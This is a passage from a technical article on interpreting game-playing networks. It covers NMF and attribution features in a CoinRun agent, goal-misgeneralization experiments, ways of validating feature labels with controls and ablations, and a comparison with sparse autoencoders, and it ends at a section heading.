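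Most of the features that detect objects are in layer 2b, which has 32 channels. One earlier step halves the image, so each channel is a 32 by 32 grid if the convolutions preserve the size of their input. The filter sizes imply that each activation in this layer depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, which is large enough for a whole object but much smaller than the screen. Features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns, and those in later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

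This neat division is partly due to the network's design. To make the network interpretable, Hilton's team removed the shortcuts and used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. With more layers, the object features were spread out and mixed with less readable ones. AlphaZero's designers made no such changes, so CoinRun is a favourable case for NMF.

### Sixteen features and their dataset examples

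The team sampled a few thousand widely spaced observations from the agent's play, stacked layer 2b's activation vectors in the way McGrath and colleagues later did for chess, and ran NMF with K = 16. To find out what each feature detects, they used dataset examples, which are real game states where a feature is strongly present. They looked for the places where each feature was strongest, limited how many came from any one screen position, and cut out the surrounding patch of each image.

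The team had first tried a method that works well on image classifiers, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a feature as strong as possible. Beyond the first layer, this produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can identify objects from small configurations of pixels, which works reliably in real frames but gives unpredictable results on other images.

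From the examples, they wrote a label for each of the 16 features:

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step; left edge of box; top left corner of box; left end of platform (two features); right end of platform (two features); left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |
| Coins, obstacles and characters | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right |
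| Screen edges and velocity | Velocity info or left edge of screen; top/right edge of screen |

Ten of the 16 labels describe scenery. None mentions lava or enemies moving left, although both can kill the agent.

Examples chosen for their strength can be misleading. Every example shown for the feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contains a buzzsaw, but Hilton later pointed out that the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. Showing some examples of medium strength as well would help.

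A feature can also detect different things in different parts of the screen, so the team made a second display, built from the observation with the strongest response at each screen position. For the coin feature, coins appear on the right of this display, and the white velocity square appears in the top left corner. Most of the left half is blank because coins never appear there.

This double use probably doesn't harm the network. A coin can't appear in the top left corner, and the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so a response there can affect the output differently. But an analyst who saw only the strongest examples overall might find only coins and miss the link with velocity.

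### From activations to attributions

A platform edge can produce strong activations in almost every frame but have little effect on the agent's chances of success. To find features with a larger effect, the team factorised attributions, which divide the network's output among its activations.

Let A(x) be the activations of layer 2b for an observation x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value changes with that activation. This fails when an effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the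 output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

Hilton's team applied the method to layer 2b with a baseline in which every activation is 0:

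attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, ∇F is the gradient of F, and α scales all the activations from 0 to their real values. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the real value and the value at the baseline. The team approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 evaluations, so the CoinRun attributions may add up to this difference less exactly.

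F(0) is of the same order as the agent's average value rather than close to zero, so large positive and negative attributions may nearly cancel in a typical frame. The team calls positive attributions "good news", meaning that they raise the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and negative ones "bad news".

Because some attributions are negative, the procedure needs an extra step before NMF:

1. Compute the attributions of layer 2b for a few thousand observations.
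2. Flatten them into rows, with one row per screen position and one column per channel.
3. Split each row into its positive and negative parts. For example, (0.03, −0.02, 0) becomes (0.03, 0, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0).
4. Stack all these rows and run NMF.
5. For each frame, draw one map of every feature's positive coefficients and another of its negative ones.

Positive and negative attributions share the same feature vectors, so a buzzsaw feature can appear on either map. The team could instead have put the two parts side by side in a single row of 64 entries, but a feature could then have combined a positive attribution in one channel with a negative one in another. Stacking prevents this. In the example above, it puts channels 1 and 2 in separate rows, so the data from this position don't lead NMF to group them, even if both respond to the same object.

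Factorising attributions instead of activations favours features that affect the output. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 4 on 100 rows, and a coin channel has an activation of 4 on 10 other rows. Their squared activations add up to 1,600 and 160, so NMF with K = 1 keeps the wall. Now suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.001 to the value for the wall and 0.01 for the coin. The attributions are 0.004 and 0.04, and their squares add up to 0.0016 and 0.016, so NMF keeps the coin even though it is active on a tenth as many rows.

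With K = 4, factorising the attributions gave features for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The team reports that these are more relevant than the first four of the 16 activation features, which include two kinds of wall and the end of a platform. The comparison is unfair because the order of NMF features is arbitrary unless the analyst sorts them, and factorising the activations with K = 4 could have given a different set. The feature for enemies moving left is better evidence for the team's claim, since none of the 16 activation features was labelled that way.

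*CRAFT* (2023) reverses this order for image classifiers, running NMF on the activations first and then measuring how much each feature influences the prediction. This also shows which features are present but unimportant. But if the factorisation misses a rare, influential pattern, measuring influence afterwards can't recover it.

### Hallucinated objects and a hidden buzzsaw

Hilton's team displayed the maps over whole episodes, with a colour for each feature. To find frames to examine, they searched for timesteps at which an action turned out much better or worse than the network's value function had predicted, because either something unexpected had happened there or the prediction was wrong.

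In two of these frames, the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, set off the coin feature and raised the value from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. In the other, the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's grey-blue character crouching against a mottled background, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. That frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution was on the character. Neither error lasted long enough to change the agent's behaviour.

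The value alone would have shown that something was wrong in these frames, but not which part of the image caused it. The maps narrowed the cause to one place and one kind of object. The team could have tested this explanation by painting over the yellow-brown shape and checking whether the value fell back to 95%.

The maps also helped explain some of the agent's failures. In one, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent's character was in the air. The network has no memory, so while the buzzsaw was hidden, nothing in the network's input indicated the danger. The character drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform where the character was about to land moved below the edge of the screen.

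The team chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how often the maps explain a failure. Chance also contributes to the failures. The agent samples its actions from the network's output probabilities, so an unlucky choice can kill the character even when every object feature is correct.

### Unexpected signs and large residuals

Attributions usually have the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but there are exceptions. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature has a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The team's best guess is that when objects always occur together, the network can divide the credit between them in odd ways.

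Their example is the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall always appear together. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when they come into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same result on every training level, so training does little to favour either. They would differ only if the coin and wall appeared separately, in which case a coin alone would add 1% in the first version and 3% in the second.

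The choice of attribution method also affects how credit is divided between inputs. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns the whole output to the first. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss another method that assigns half to each, and they accept that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers attribution reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Two convolutional and three fully connected layers separate layer 2b from the value, so the reliability of the CoinRun attributions is less certain.

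NMF features can also fit unusual frames poorly. In the frame with the hallucinated buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative attributions, and a significant part of the attribution didn't fit any combination of the feature vectors. The team displays this part as a separate "residual". They suggest that outliers have little influence on NMF because every frame has equal weight. But squared error gives more weight to frames with extreme values, so the reason may instead be that a sample of a few thousand frames contains hardly any like this one.

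Residuals are most likely to be large in the frames that an analyst investigating an error wants to understand. The explanation of the hallucinated buzzsaw is therefore less secure than that of the hallucinated coin. A reader can see this only because the residuals are displayed.

### What NMF adds when features are single channels

In layer 2b, the feature vectors from both activations and attributions were close to single channels. This made it easy for the team to switch off a feature by editing the network's weights, but it also makes it unclear whether they needed NMF.

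If every feature vector were exactly one channel, keeping the K channels with the largest sums of squared attributions would give the lowest reconstruction error, and the coefficients would be those channels' attributions. An analyst could find these channels by sorting 32 numbers, without random starts or the risk of a poor local minimum. This ranking would be worth publishing next to the NMF features, because any difference between them would show what the factorisation contributes.

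*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) works directly with individual channels of an agent in a maze game from Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games that also includes a version of CoinRun. It replaces the activations of channels that track the location of the goal, a piece of cheese, with those from other mazes. This approach would probably work less well in AlphaZero, where at least one channel seems to combine two unrelated patterns.

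NMF is still useful in CoinRun because the analyst doesn't know beforehand whether the channels need combining. The factorisation could have returned mixtures of many channels but didn't, which is some evidence that single channels are sensible units in this layer. Stacking the positive and negative parts weakens this evidence because it discourages some mixtures. But stacking can't fully explain the result, since the features from ordinary activations were also close to single channels.

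A simple measure of how close a feature vector is to a single channel is the share of its squared length that comes from its largest entry. This share is 1 for a single channel and 1/2 for the bishop vector (1, 0, 1) from the worked example. Publishing these shares would also allow a comparison with AlphaZero, where the value of NMF depends much more on finding useful combinations of channels.

### Agents that ignore a moved coin

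An agent can do well in ordinary CoinRun without looking for the coin, because running to the right always leads to it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Hilton's published agent did the same when the team tested it.

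*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level prevented it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The high percentages mean that agents run into many coins by accident.

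These results seem to conflict with Hilton's maps, where the coin has a positive attribution. Langosco's team therefore used the same tools on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. When they ran the factorisation again on these levels, they found no clear coin feature. Several features had coins among their examples, but some of these also had buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered this part of the analysis inconclusive.

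Hilton raised two objections. The first was that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced that version, confirms that it doesn't paint the velocity into the image. The agent therefore faced a second change besides the moved coin, and this change could affect the coin feature directly, since that feature also responds to the velocity square.

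Hilton also objected that Langosco's team had used the modified levels both to choose the feature vectors and to calculate the attributions. If the coin's attributions were weaker on those levels, NMF could replace the coin feature with others, even though the network still detected coins. Hilton suggested taking the feature vectors from the original levels and calculating attributions for them on the modified ones. The feature would then have the same meaning in both, and only its coefficients could change.

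If the coin's attribution did fall, the analyst would still need to find out why. With integrated gradients, an attribution is an activation multiplied by its average gradient. Suppose a coin channel has an activation of 3 and an average gradient of 0.01 on ordinary levels, so its attribution is 0.03. On modified levels, the attribution could fall to 0.006 either because the activation drops to 0.6, which would mean that the early layers detect the coin less well, or because the average gradient drops to 0.002, which would mean that the later layers use it less. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

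For the final version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues instead compared values directly, using agents trained on the Procgen version of CoinRun. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the value was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped the gradients of the value with respect to the pixels. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the signs were again hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The difficulty with signs therefore also arises without NMF or hidden-layer attributions.

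Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value output doesn't choose the actions, so even a perfect account of it may not explain where the agent goes. Integrated gradients also work for the action outputs, and factorising the resulting attributions would be a better way to study why the agent runs past the coin.

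In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a different agent using only comparisons of values. They made small changes to the observed state and recorded how the value changed. They found that the value reflects when a diamond can be collected and how food and water affect health. This method avoids having to divide credit among activations, but the analyst has to decide what to change. Features from NMF could suggest changes the analyst would not have thought of.

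## Testing whether a feature means what people think it means

A few maps can suggest a name for a feature but can't confirm that the name is right. A label such as "squares the opponent can move to" implies that the coefficients are high on those squares and low on all others, even in positions nobody has looked at. Readers also tend to assume that the network uses this information, but maps can't show whether it does.

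McGrath and colleagues say that the best way to validate a label would be to intervene on the network's input. For the standard of proof they cite Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, who take one idea through four versions, from very weak to strong. The idea concerns units that respond selectively to a feature, such as curves in an image:

- **Very weak:** such units are the foundation of the network. No result could refute this.
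- **Weak:** such units exist. This can be tested, but some might exist by chance.
- **Average:** switching them off lowers the network's accuracy.
- **Strong:** switching off curve detectors lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the detectors are. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a combined direction should do more damage.

Feature 11 in block 3 of AlphaZero seems to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square. Strong evidence for this interpretation might be that removing the feature makes the network misjudge exchanges of pieces but has little effect in quiet positions. The published evidence is much weaker, since it consists of people looking at maps of the feature.

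### Looking at examples

Inspection is useful for proposing labels and rejecting bad ones, since a few clear counterexamples can be enough, but it is a poor way to confirm that a label is right. Leavitt and Morcos compare it to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already expect, and advise researchers to be most sceptical of the pictures that feel most intuitive. Researchers probably used the same 50 positions to choose the labels for AlphaZero's features and to support them.

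The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be much more misleading than random ones. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where they read the ten sentences that most activated each of several single units in the language model BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in a label that didn't fit the other two.

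Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80% of the units, but also for 82% of random directions in activation space, compared with 14% of the sets picked at random. So a unit's top sentences did have something in common, but this was not evidence that the unit was a special direction for the network. Across four collections of sentences, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

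Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the group of similar sentences furthest along a direction changes with the collection.

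An arbitrary direction could easily look meaningful in chess too. Positions from one opening have most of their pieces on the same squares, so the positions that activate the direction most strongly might all come from, say, the Ruy Lopez. An analyst can guard against this by taking at most one position from each game, searching openings, endgames and puzzles separately, and including positions that activate the direction moderately.

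### Statistics over many boards

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict legal Othello moves. They split its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They first displayed the 64 boards that activated each feature most, but found the patterns hard to see and the display "very prone to interpretability illusions".

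They replaced it with seven statistics over the 2,048 strongest of 1.2 million boards:

- which player had just moved;
- where the last move was;
- which moves were legal;
- whose pieces were on each tile;
- which pieces had been flipped;
- which tiles were empty;
- how long the game had lasted.

For one first-layer feature, the map of last moves was blank except for tile f-1, where a player had just moved in all 2,048 boards. Someone looking at 64 crowded boards could easily miss this, because the last move is only one piece among many.

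The statistics still cover only the 2,048 boards that activate the feature most strongly, or 0.17% of the 1.2 million. Nearly every tile gets one move in a full game of about 60 moves, so f-1 was probably the last move on around 20,000 boards. The 2,048 boards are about a tenth of these. The label "last move was f-1" may be right, or the feature may respond only to some moves on f-1, such as those that flip a piece in a particular direction. The map of flipped pieces would help to rule this out, but measuring the feature's activation on the other 18,000 boards would test it directly.

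Averaging can also obscure what a feature responds to. The map of whose pieces are on each tile adds 1 for the current player's piece and subtracts 1 for the opponent's. If a tile holds the current player's piece half the time and the opponent's the other half, its total is 0, the same as for a tile that is always empty. The map of empty tiles distinguishes these two cases, but a feature that responds to a relation, such as two neighbouring tiles holding pieces of the same colour, might not show up in any of the seven displays.

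### Human ratings in CoinRun

Ratings can quantify how readable features are on inspection. Hilton's team used them in CoinRun to test what they call the diversity hypothesis, the idea that a network usually develops readable features of a certain kind, such as features for objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, but it uses a small set of images for them and always follows the same few rules. This would explain why the team could read the features for objects but not those for colours or for combinations of objects.

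The argument for the "only if" part is that an agent that sees few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need features that work elsewhere. The team is less confident in the "if" part, because a feature must also be useful for the task, however diverse the data are.

To test the hypothesis, researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two training runs for each number of levels. They factorised each agent's attributions into 8 features, and two researchers independently rated how interpretable these were. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its effect on the value made sense (for example, a background object shouldn't affect the value).

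| Training levels | New levels completed (runs 1, 2) | Run 1 ratings (raters 1, 2) | Run 2 ratings (raters 1, 2) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81%, 64.13% | 52.5%, 8.75% | 15%, 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 66.95%, 67.64% | 22.5%, 8.75% | 13.75%, 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.93%, 73.46% | 11.25%, 10% | 15%, 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.87%, 90.36% | 45%, 26.25% | 23.75%, 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.53%, 97.44% | 90%, 56.25% | 53.75%, 72.5% | 68% |
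| 30,000 | 98.66%, 98.89% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.25%, 99.35% | 91.25%, 70% | 96.25%, 77.5% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the agents differed mainly in how well they performed on new ones. The ratings rise with that ability, averaging below 21% for agents trained on up to 1,000 levels and about 84% for those trained on 30,000 or more.

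Individual ratings are much less reliable than the trend. For the first agent trained on 100 levels, the two raters' scores differ by the equivalent of 3.5 features out of 8. For an agent trained on 10,000 levels, they differ by 34 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of 1.25%, a tenth of one feature out of eight, so the raters evidently gave partial credit. They may have disagreed partly about how much credit to give a half-readable feature.

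The team calls the rating process subjective and noisy and admits two further flaws. The raters did not see the number of training levels but could partly guess it, because an agent that has memorised its levels predicts the remaining time well and has a smoother value graph. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could exaggerate the trend. The team considers the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

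The rating criteria cause another difficulty. An agent that has memorised its levels may use background objects to judge its progress. A feature that tracks those objects could be clear, yet raters would mark it down because background objects shouldn't matter. The scores therefore partly build in the link between readability and generalisation. The experiment would be more convincing if the raters had scored consistency and good sense separately.

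Researchers still use human ratings to test features, including those of a chess transformer in 2026. High ratings show that people can put a feature into words, but two raters can agree on a wrong label. Prediction is a better test of understanding. Someone who understands a chess feature should be able to predict where on the board it will be active in a new position. Leavitt and Morcos review one study in which heatmaps of the important parts of an image did not help people predict a network's answers, and another in which they helped only slightly.

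### Turning a label into a program

A program can make the same kind of prediction for thousands of positions. McGrath and colleagues wrote their probe concepts as functions of a position, such as whether the player can capture something on d2. A coefficient map needs a function that also takes a square. For feature 11, it would return the number of the opponent's pieces that can move to that square. The 2021 paper does not run this test on its four published features, but it would go as follows:

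1. Write the label as a function before looking at any test positions.
2. Choose positions from games that were not used for the factorisation or for naming the feature.
3. Run the network on them and solve for the new coefficients, keeping the feature vectors fixed.
4. Compute the function on every square, rotating the board when Black is to move.
5. Compare the two sets of numbers.

Here is an invented example with only eight squares. The opponent has a knight on e7, which can reach d5 and f5.

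| Square | Coefficient | Opponent's pieces that can move there | Either side's pieces that can move there | Opponent's knights that can move there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| e5 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| f5 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each of the last three columns is a possible label. A square is shaded if its coefficient is above 0, and a label picks a square if its count there is above 0. Precision is the share of picked squares that are shaded, and recall is the share of shaded squares that the label picks. Overlap is the number of squares that are both picked and shaded, divided by the number that are picked, shaded or both. Correlation compares the counts with the coefficients themselves, so it also accounts for the depth of the shading.

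| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's pieces | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.91 |
| Either side's pieces | 3/6 | 3/4 | 3/7 | 0.70 |
| Opponent's knights | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.68 |

Reporting only recall can make a label that is too broad look good, and reporting only precision can do the same for one that is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" has perfect overlap.

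The feature has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of the opponent's pieces that can reach a square. If the label recorded only whether any of them can reach it, the correlation would fall to 0.68. In this example, the feature behaves more like a count than a marker for squares the opponent can reach.

The errors can also show how to improve the label. Suppose the unexplained shading on f4 falls on an opponent's pawn that one of the opponent's pieces defends. A label that also counts defenders would give f4 a 1. This raises the overlap to 4/5 and the correlation to 0.94, which favours defence over movement as the explanation. AlphaZero's published maps do not settle that question. Because the analyst used these squares to improve the label, the new version needs a test on fresh positions.

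Pieces reach central squares more often than corners, so a feature that is stronger in the centre would correlate with feature 11's label even if it did not track the counts. An analyst can measure how much this inflates the scores by pairing each coefficient map with the counts from a different position, since any correlation that remains comes from the general shape of the board. The positions should also come from many different games, because the 64 squares of one board are far from independent tests.

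### Controls

A correlation of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninteresting feature would score. McGrath and colleagues had such baselines for their probes: random targets gave a score of zero everywhere, and for many concepts the raw input and an untrained network scored low. Similar controls would work for NMF:

- **An untrained network.** Run the factorisation on a network with the same design but random weights, and test the label on its features. A similar score would mean that training had little to do with the match.
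- **Random directions.** Replace the feature vectors with random non-negative ones and solve only for the coefficients. A similar score would mean that the factorisation had not found anything special.
- **The raw input.** Predict the label directly from the pieces around each square. If this is easy, the label may be right, but the feature could be little more than a copy of the input.

Each control should get as many chances to match a label as the real features get. If an analyst tries a label on all 36 features of a block and reports the best match, the analyst should compare it with the best match among 36 features from the untrained network.

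Comparisons with random controls have raised doubts about sparse autoencoder features. In a common test, a language model describes each feature, and the test measures how well the description matches the feature's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from transformers with random weights can score almost as well on this test as features from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the network through its features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

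Some tests do distinguish a trained model from a random one. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model's activations and 84% on a random model's. Autoencoders trained on the real model also did better on most tests that use human labels. But the random model's features scored higher on one of these tests, which measures how selectively a change to the features disrupts a probe. An analyst therefore can't assume that a test is sensitive to training and has to run the random-model control each time.

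None of this work concerns NMF on a game network. AlphaZero's diagonal features might do well against such controls. Random filters would also spread a bishop's signal across the board, but nothing would make them stop it at the first piece in its way. Squares just behind a blocking piece would therefore be a particularly good test set.

### Changing the position

Even a label that beats every control may only be correlated with what the feature detects, so the analyst should also test it by changing the input. In the invented example, the analyst could remove the knight from e7 and recompute the counts. If no other piece gains or loses a move, the count should drop from 2 to 1 on d5 and from 3 to 2 on f5, and stay the same on the other six squares. If the coefficients change in the same way, the knight was causing part of the shading on those two squares. Repeating this with other pieces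 would test the whole label.

Editing a chess position is harder than it looks because AlphaZero's input also contains the seven previous positions. If an analyst removes a knight from only the current position, the input shows a change that the rules may not allow. The analyst would have to remove the knight from all eight positions and check that the moves between them are still legal.

Concepts are also entangled, as in McGrath and colleagues' example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen away would stop the opponent from capturing it, but would also put the king in check and change many other things. To find out which change affected the feature, an analyst needs several edits that have only the change of interest in common.

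### Removing a feature from the network

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the feature. For that, the analyst has to change the network itself. Hilton's team did this in CoinRun by editing the weights so that the agent became blind to one feature at a time. If v is the feature vector, the edit uses the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying an activation vector by P subtracts the part that lies along v and keeps everything at right angles to it. The team built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so that the layer ignored the feature at every position on the screen. Because the feature vectors were close to single channels, this was almost the same as setting one channel's outgoing weights to zero.

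They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent with the buzzsaws made invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
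| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made deaths at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the number of deaths from other causes. The prediction tested here is close to the strong kind Leavitt and Morcos ask for, because it specifies which situations should go wrong. The two edits also serve as controls for each other. General damage to the network would have made every kind of failure more common, but the agent that was blind to enemies avoided buzzsaws as well as before.

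However, the network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the buzzsaws were actually invisible, the agent died at them in 32.20% of levels, and the edit produced only about 39% of that increase in deaths. The team repeated the procedure but could not raise this share above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The label "buzzsaw" is therefore accurate for what the feature contributes, but calling it "the buzzsaw detector" would overstate its role.

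The edit to the enemy feature had a less specific effect. Failures caused by enemies moving left rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but those caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97% (12 levels to 97). The team reports no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities and points out that enemies can change direction, so some that the agent failed to see may have turned round before hitting it. That is plausible, but the increase is too large to be chance, and the feature may also help the agent notice enemies moving right. Counting only collisions with enemies that had never turned would show whether it does.

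A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. The network may have a spare detector, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that normally dormant parts of a language model can take over when another part is removed. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, yet removing it barely affected the network's ability to recognise sentiment. Removal also tests only whether the trained network needs a feature. To test whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, the team could have added the buzzsaw feature at an empty place on the screen and checked whether the agent tried to avoid it.

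### Why the same edit would be harder in AlphaZero

The edit worked well in CoinRun partly because each feature was nearly a single channel. With mixed feature vectors, it can remove too much. In the earlier example of a square attacked by both a bishop and a rook, the activations are (2, 3, 5), and the bishop's vector is (1, 0, 1) with a coefficient of 2. Subtracting the bishop's contribution leaves (0, 3, 3), which is exactly the rook's. Multiplying by P instead gives (−1.5, 3, 1.5), because the two vectors overlap in channel 3. This damages the rook feature and creates a negative activation, which the network never produces. He et al. note a similar side effect from removing sparse autoencoder features by projection. For NMF, subtracting the coefficient times the feature vector is safer.

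A direction that mixes channels can also give a false positive. Suppose channel 1 tracks bishops, but later layers ignore it. Channel 2 is always 0 on real positions, but later layers would respond if it changed. The network uses neither channel to deal with bishops. But if an analyst removes the direction (1, 1) from the activations (1, 0), the result is (0.5, −0.5). This changes channel 2 and therefore the output, so the network appears to use the direction to process information about bishops.

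*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this kind of illusion and demonstrates it in two real settings. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that the paper's definition is too broad, because it also classes as illusory a direction that the paper treats as obviously genuine. For an NMF feature, a reasonable precaution is to repeat the edit on each of the vector's large channels separately and check whether the effect comes from channels that vary with the label.

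AlphaZero's shortcuts make it harder to remove a feature than it was in Hilton's CoinRun network, which has no shortcuts, so everything had to pass through the edited layer. In AlphaZero, the same change to the next block's weights would hide the feature from that block's convolutions, but the shortcut would still carry it to later blocks. An analyst would have to subtract the feature directly from the block's activations, before the shortcut copies them. For feature 11, the analyst would then compare the network's evaluations before and after the subtraction, in positions with several possible exchanges and in quiet ones with none.

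## How other methods of finding features in game networks compare

Most recent work on features in game networks uses sparse autoencoders or methods derived from them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply NMF to such a network. Like NMF, the newer methods reconstruct activations by adding features together with non-negative coefficients, but they use far more features and allow feature vectors to have negative entries.

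### How a sparse autoencoder differs from NMF

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. For an activation vector z, it computes

f = ReLU(Wz + b)

ẑ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c

Here f₁ to f_m are the coefficients, d₁ to d_m are feature vectors of length 1, and c is a constant vector. In a common version, training adjusts all the weights to minimise

average of ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

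The first term is the reconstruction error that NMF also minimises, and the ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative. But the feature vectors can have negative entries, so the method also works on networks whose activations can be negative.

The second term in a sparse autoencoder's loss penalises every active feature, which keeps most coefficients at zero. It also makes having more features than channels useful. NMF with 256 features can already reconstruct AlphaZero's activations perfectly, so a 257th cannot lower the error. In a sparse autoencoder, an extra feature can still lower the penalty by replacing several active features with one.

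Penalising the sum of the coefficients can produce features for combinations. In the worked example, the bishop and rook vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), combine to give (2, 3, 5) for the square that both pieces attack. After rescaling to length 1, they need coefficients of 2.83 and 4.24, which add up to 7.07. A single feature of length 1 pointing along (2, 3, 5) needs a coefficient of only 6.16. If a spare feature is available, the penalty therefore favours a separate "bishop and rook attack" feature, even though it is simpler to describe the square with one feature for each piece.

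The penalty also makes coefficients too small. If one feature with a coefficient of 3 would rebuild a vector, and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at a coefficient of 2.8.

A sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients in one pass, while NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new square. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that this speed seems to be the autoencoder's main advantage over older methods of sparse decomposition. Those methods sometimes find better features, because they choose the coefficients by optimisation.

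### Recovering the board from lists of moves

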